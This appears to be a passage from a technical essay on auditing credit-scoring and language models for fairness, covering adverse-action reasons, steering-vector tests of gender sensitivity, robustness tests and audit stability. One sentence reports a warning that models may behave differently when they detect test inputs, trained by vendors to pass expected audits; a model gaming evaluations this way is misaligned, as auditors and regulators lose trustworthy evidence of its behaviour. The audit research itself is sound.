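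Some refusals can be explained without a comparison group. If a bankruptcy triggers automatic denial, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If a system combines a score with a human review and the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. An auditor should therefore find out which part of the system refused the applicant before computing any attributions.

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars relevant to AI lending (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). One addressed whether lenders that use AI may rely on the CFPB's sample checklist of reasons when those reasons are inaccurate (CFPB, 2023). The other, from 2022, covered complex algorithms. The commentary still requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered.

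In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not specify a method or a reference population. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it is less clear whether the delay also affects the right to an explanation.

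### Does the model use sex?

The credit formula has no term for sex, so changing the sex on a record never changes the score, even when the edited record is unrealistic. But suppose women who apply have incomes 0.5 lower on average than men who apply, and the same average debt. Their average score is then 1.5 lower. An auditor can learn from edited records that the model doesn't use sex directly, but needs the scores of real applicants to find this difference.

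American law has recently separated these two findings. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 eliminated the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to concentrate on disparate treatment and on proxy discrimination, in which another feature stands in for a protected one. It also advises them to keep analyzing unequal results, because they can still be liable for these under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Most lenders will probably still need both kinds of test.

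Testing for direct use is harder when the model is a language model, because a text can convey gender through names, pronouns and many other words. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change gender inside the model instead. A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a concept. Their test of credit decisions works like this:

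1. Turn 1,000 German loan applications into text, with gender set to "unknown", and ask the model whether each applicant is a good or bad credit risk.
2. Use a separate set of gendered sentences to find the model's direction for gender.
3. Remove whatever each application's activation already contains in that direction. Then add λ times the steering vector, with λ running from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2.
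4. Fit a straight line to the probability of "bad" as λ changes. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

They compared this with two tests that change only the text: setting the gender field to male or female, and inserting a first name. In the table, a negative number means the model predicted bad credit less often for women. The text results are in percentage points, and the steering results in percentage points per unit of λ.

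| Model | Gender field | Names over 60% one sex | Names almost entirely one sex | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −0.54 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −0.50 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.59 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −0.23 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

An auditor who changed only the gender field would find little bias in Llama-3.1, but strongly gendered names produce a gap about six times as large as changing that field does. The set of names is itself a perturbation distribution, and the gap for Llama-3.1 shrinks from 4.26 to 0.54 when the set includes more ambiguous names. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, changing the gender field produces a gap with the opposite sign from the other tests.

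Cyberey and colleagues take the results for names as evidence that steering detects real risks. This is persuasive for Llama-3.1, where an ordinary change to the text produced a gap of similar size, but less so for Qwen2.5, where even the most gendered names had a smaller effect than the gender field. The steering scores are also hard to compare with the others, because λ spans two units from its masculine end to its feminine end.

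The strength of the steering was set using gendered sentences, and a loan application may never contain a signal that strong. Steering can therefore show that a model's decisions depend on its internal representation of gender, but not how large the effect would be for actual customers. If a bank's form asks for sex but not names, the result for the gender field is closer to what those customers would experience.

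The size of a steering result can also depend heavily on the text used to find the direction. In a simulated court task, the legal model Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American dialect 2.9 percentage points more often than speakers of mainstream English, but when the prompt stated the defendant's race, it convicted black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. Steering towards the model's representation of black identity raised convictions, with a score of 19.7 using a direction from one collection of texts and 4.6 using a direction from another. Unlike the dialect and stated-race results, the two steering results agree on the sign, but they do not give a reliable estimate of the size.

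### Using Sobol' indices to look for side effects

Changing an activation might also disturb the model's representation of credit history or savings. Cyberey and colleagues checked for this by computing first-order Sobol' indices for the other variables, with and without each change to gender. If a change affects only gender, the indices should stay about the same.

Among the five most influential variables for each model, the largest shift was 0.01 with steering, 0.02 with the gender field and 0.07 with names. For Qwen2.5, adding names raised the index for the applicant's checking account from 0.15 to 0.22. A name may carry information besides gender, such as age or ethnicity, which could explain part of the difference.

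This check could miss some side effects. It leaves out interactions and assumes independent inputs, although Cyberey and colleagues note that some variables in the credit data were correlated. It would also miss steering that halved the effect of every variable, because each variable's share of the variance would stay the same.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test input. Cyberey and colleagues warn that vendors may train models to do well on the tests the vendors expect.

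### Today's applicants and next year's

An auditor can compute Shapley effects for the small credit model to find what drives decisions across a population. With a correlation of 0.875, income accounts for 73% of the variance in scores and debt for 27%. The lender approves about 26% of applicants.

Now suppose the lender starts advertising mainly to employees of one large company, so incomes vary only half as much. The averages, the spread of debt and the correlation stay the same. Income's share falls to 29%, debt's rises to 71%, and the approval rate drops to 16%. The formula has not changed, but an auditor who relied on last year's applicants would now identify the wrong main driver.

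The auditor could estimate this in advance by giving more weight to existing applicants with incomes near the average. For an expansion into a much richer market, the auditor would have to construct new records.

### Random answers and unstable neighbours

Language models add another difficulty, because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Cyberey and colleagues avoided this in the credit test by reading the model's probabilities for "good" and "bad". When an auditor can see only the answers, a single answer before and after a change proves very little. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that needs only repeated answers:

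1. Send the original prompt k times and the changed prompt k times.
2. Convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar pairs of answers are.
3. Compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and changed answers. The difference is the effect size.
4. Pool all 2k answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and recompute the difference for each split.
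5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of splits with at least as large a difference) / (1 + the number of splits).

If 9 of 999 random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. If an auditor tests 20 changes, the simple correction that Rauba and colleagues suggest lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so this result would no longer be significant. With only 199 splits, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200 = 0.005, so no change could meet that threshold.

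Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a medical question, adding an instruction to act in a certain role. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, but five of the eight comparisons for other roles, such as a comedian or a child, were significant. For Gemma-2-9B, three medical roles changed the answers significantly and none of the other roles did. Across all nine models, 18 of 72 comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level, and we would expect about four by chance.

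The results depend on the embedding, and changes are harder to detect in long prompts. Embeddings may also be a poor fit for lending, since "we approve the loan" and "we do not approve the loan" may have similar embeddings. An auditor could compare approval rates instead.

Another of their experiments also tests whether the model changes its advice when it should. A patient's cholesterol should affect advice about heart disease, but their name should not. This test is useful in any audit because a model that gave everyone the same answer would pass every test for unwanted changes.

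Other fairness audits compare each person with the most similar people in the data, so the *nearest neighbours* serve as a small reference population. In *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, Maity (2026) studies how small errors in the features affect these audits by changing who the neighbours are. *Audit volatility* is the average change in the audit score under such errors while the model's predictions stay fixed.

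If each record can move by at most ε, the distance between two people can change by up to 2ε, because both can move. A neighbour could end up 2ε further away and an outsider 2ε closer, so the neighbours are certain to stay the same if the gap between the furthest neighbour and the nearest outsider is more than 4ε. If an applicant's tenth neighbour is at a distance of 0.50 and the eleventh person is at 0.60, errors smaller than 0.025 cannot change the ten neighbours.

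If neighbours change, Maity bounds the effect on the score. For scores between 0 and 1 averaged over ten neighbours, the bound is one tenth of the number of people who enter or leave the group. Swapping one neighbour counts as two changes, one person leaving and one entering, so the bound is 0.2, although the average could move by at most 0.1. In tests on income, bank marketing and criminal justice (COMPAS) data, volatility stayed well below the bound. Neighbourhoods were least stable in COMPAS.

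Averaging over neighbours or taking their median gave less volatile results than using only the worst comparison. But a stable audit can still be consistently wrong if its distance measure treats two applicants as similar when a lender has good reason to treat them differently.

### What the auditor needs access to

The methods above make very different demands on the organisation that runs the model.

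| Task | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Explain one refusal | The formula or many queries, plus records of the comparison group |
| Test for direct use of sex | Queries on edited records |
| Steer a concept | The model's internal activations |
| Test a language model's answers | Repeated queries and an embedding model |
| Compare similar applicants | Stored features and predictions |

The number of queries can be a practical obstacle. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, report that by default SHAP needs 500 extra queries to explain one prediction and LIME needs 5,000. Explaining 1,000 refusals would take half a million queries with SHAP and 5 million with LIME. An auditor who can reach a closed model only through a public interface cannot use steering.

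When the company allows no queries, auditors often train a copy of the model on its recorded decisions and explain the copy. Rawal and colleagues show that the explanation can change with the choice of copy. Their own method, which requires no new queries, learns how well each feature value predicts the recorded outputs while hiding other features at random.

That makes it practical for an outsider, but like DFAX, it describes what predicts a decision, which may differ from what the model uses. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, age lowered the predicted risk according to this method but raised it according to SHAP. To establish that a model ignores sex, an auditor has to be able to edit records and run the model on them, or see its formula.

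### Applying the reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution. The last column shows the checklist applied to the comparison between the refused applicant and approved applicants.

| Item | What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and the output it explains | The linear formula; the score, not the approval decision; one applicant |
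| R2 | Features and how the results display them | Standardised income and debt, with signed contributions |
| R3 | Baseline or reference distribution | Approved applicants, with averages of 1 and 0.5 |
| R4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | Marginal replacement |
| R5 | Path, or how the method samples subsets | Both orders of the two features, calculated exactly |
| R6 | Axioms the method satisfies | Contributions add up to the gap of −4; an unused feature gets 0 |
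| R7 | Approximation and random error | About ±0.2 for income if the averages come from 400 approved applicants |
| R8 | Sanity checks | Randomising the coefficients changes the contributions |
| R9 | Tests of faithfulness and stability | Setting income to 1 raises the score by 3; fresh samples give the same order |
| R10 | Known failure modes | The features are correlated, and the main reason depends on the comparison group |

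The entries for R3 and R4 matter most here because changing either one can change the main reason. R9 adds little because the test and the explanation use the same replacement values.

Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for their own credit model, which uses decision trees and 14 features. They use 1,000 reference records and report an exact calculation with no sampling error. But a different 1,000 records could give different attributions, so an entry under R7 should cover the choice of records as well as the calculation.

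The checklist also omits the question the audit is meant to answer and the other reference groups the auditor considered. For the refused applicant, I would add both. The question might be "Why did this person fail when others just passed?" The report would then give −1.5 for income and −1.5 for debt, alongside the results for all applicants and for approved applicants.
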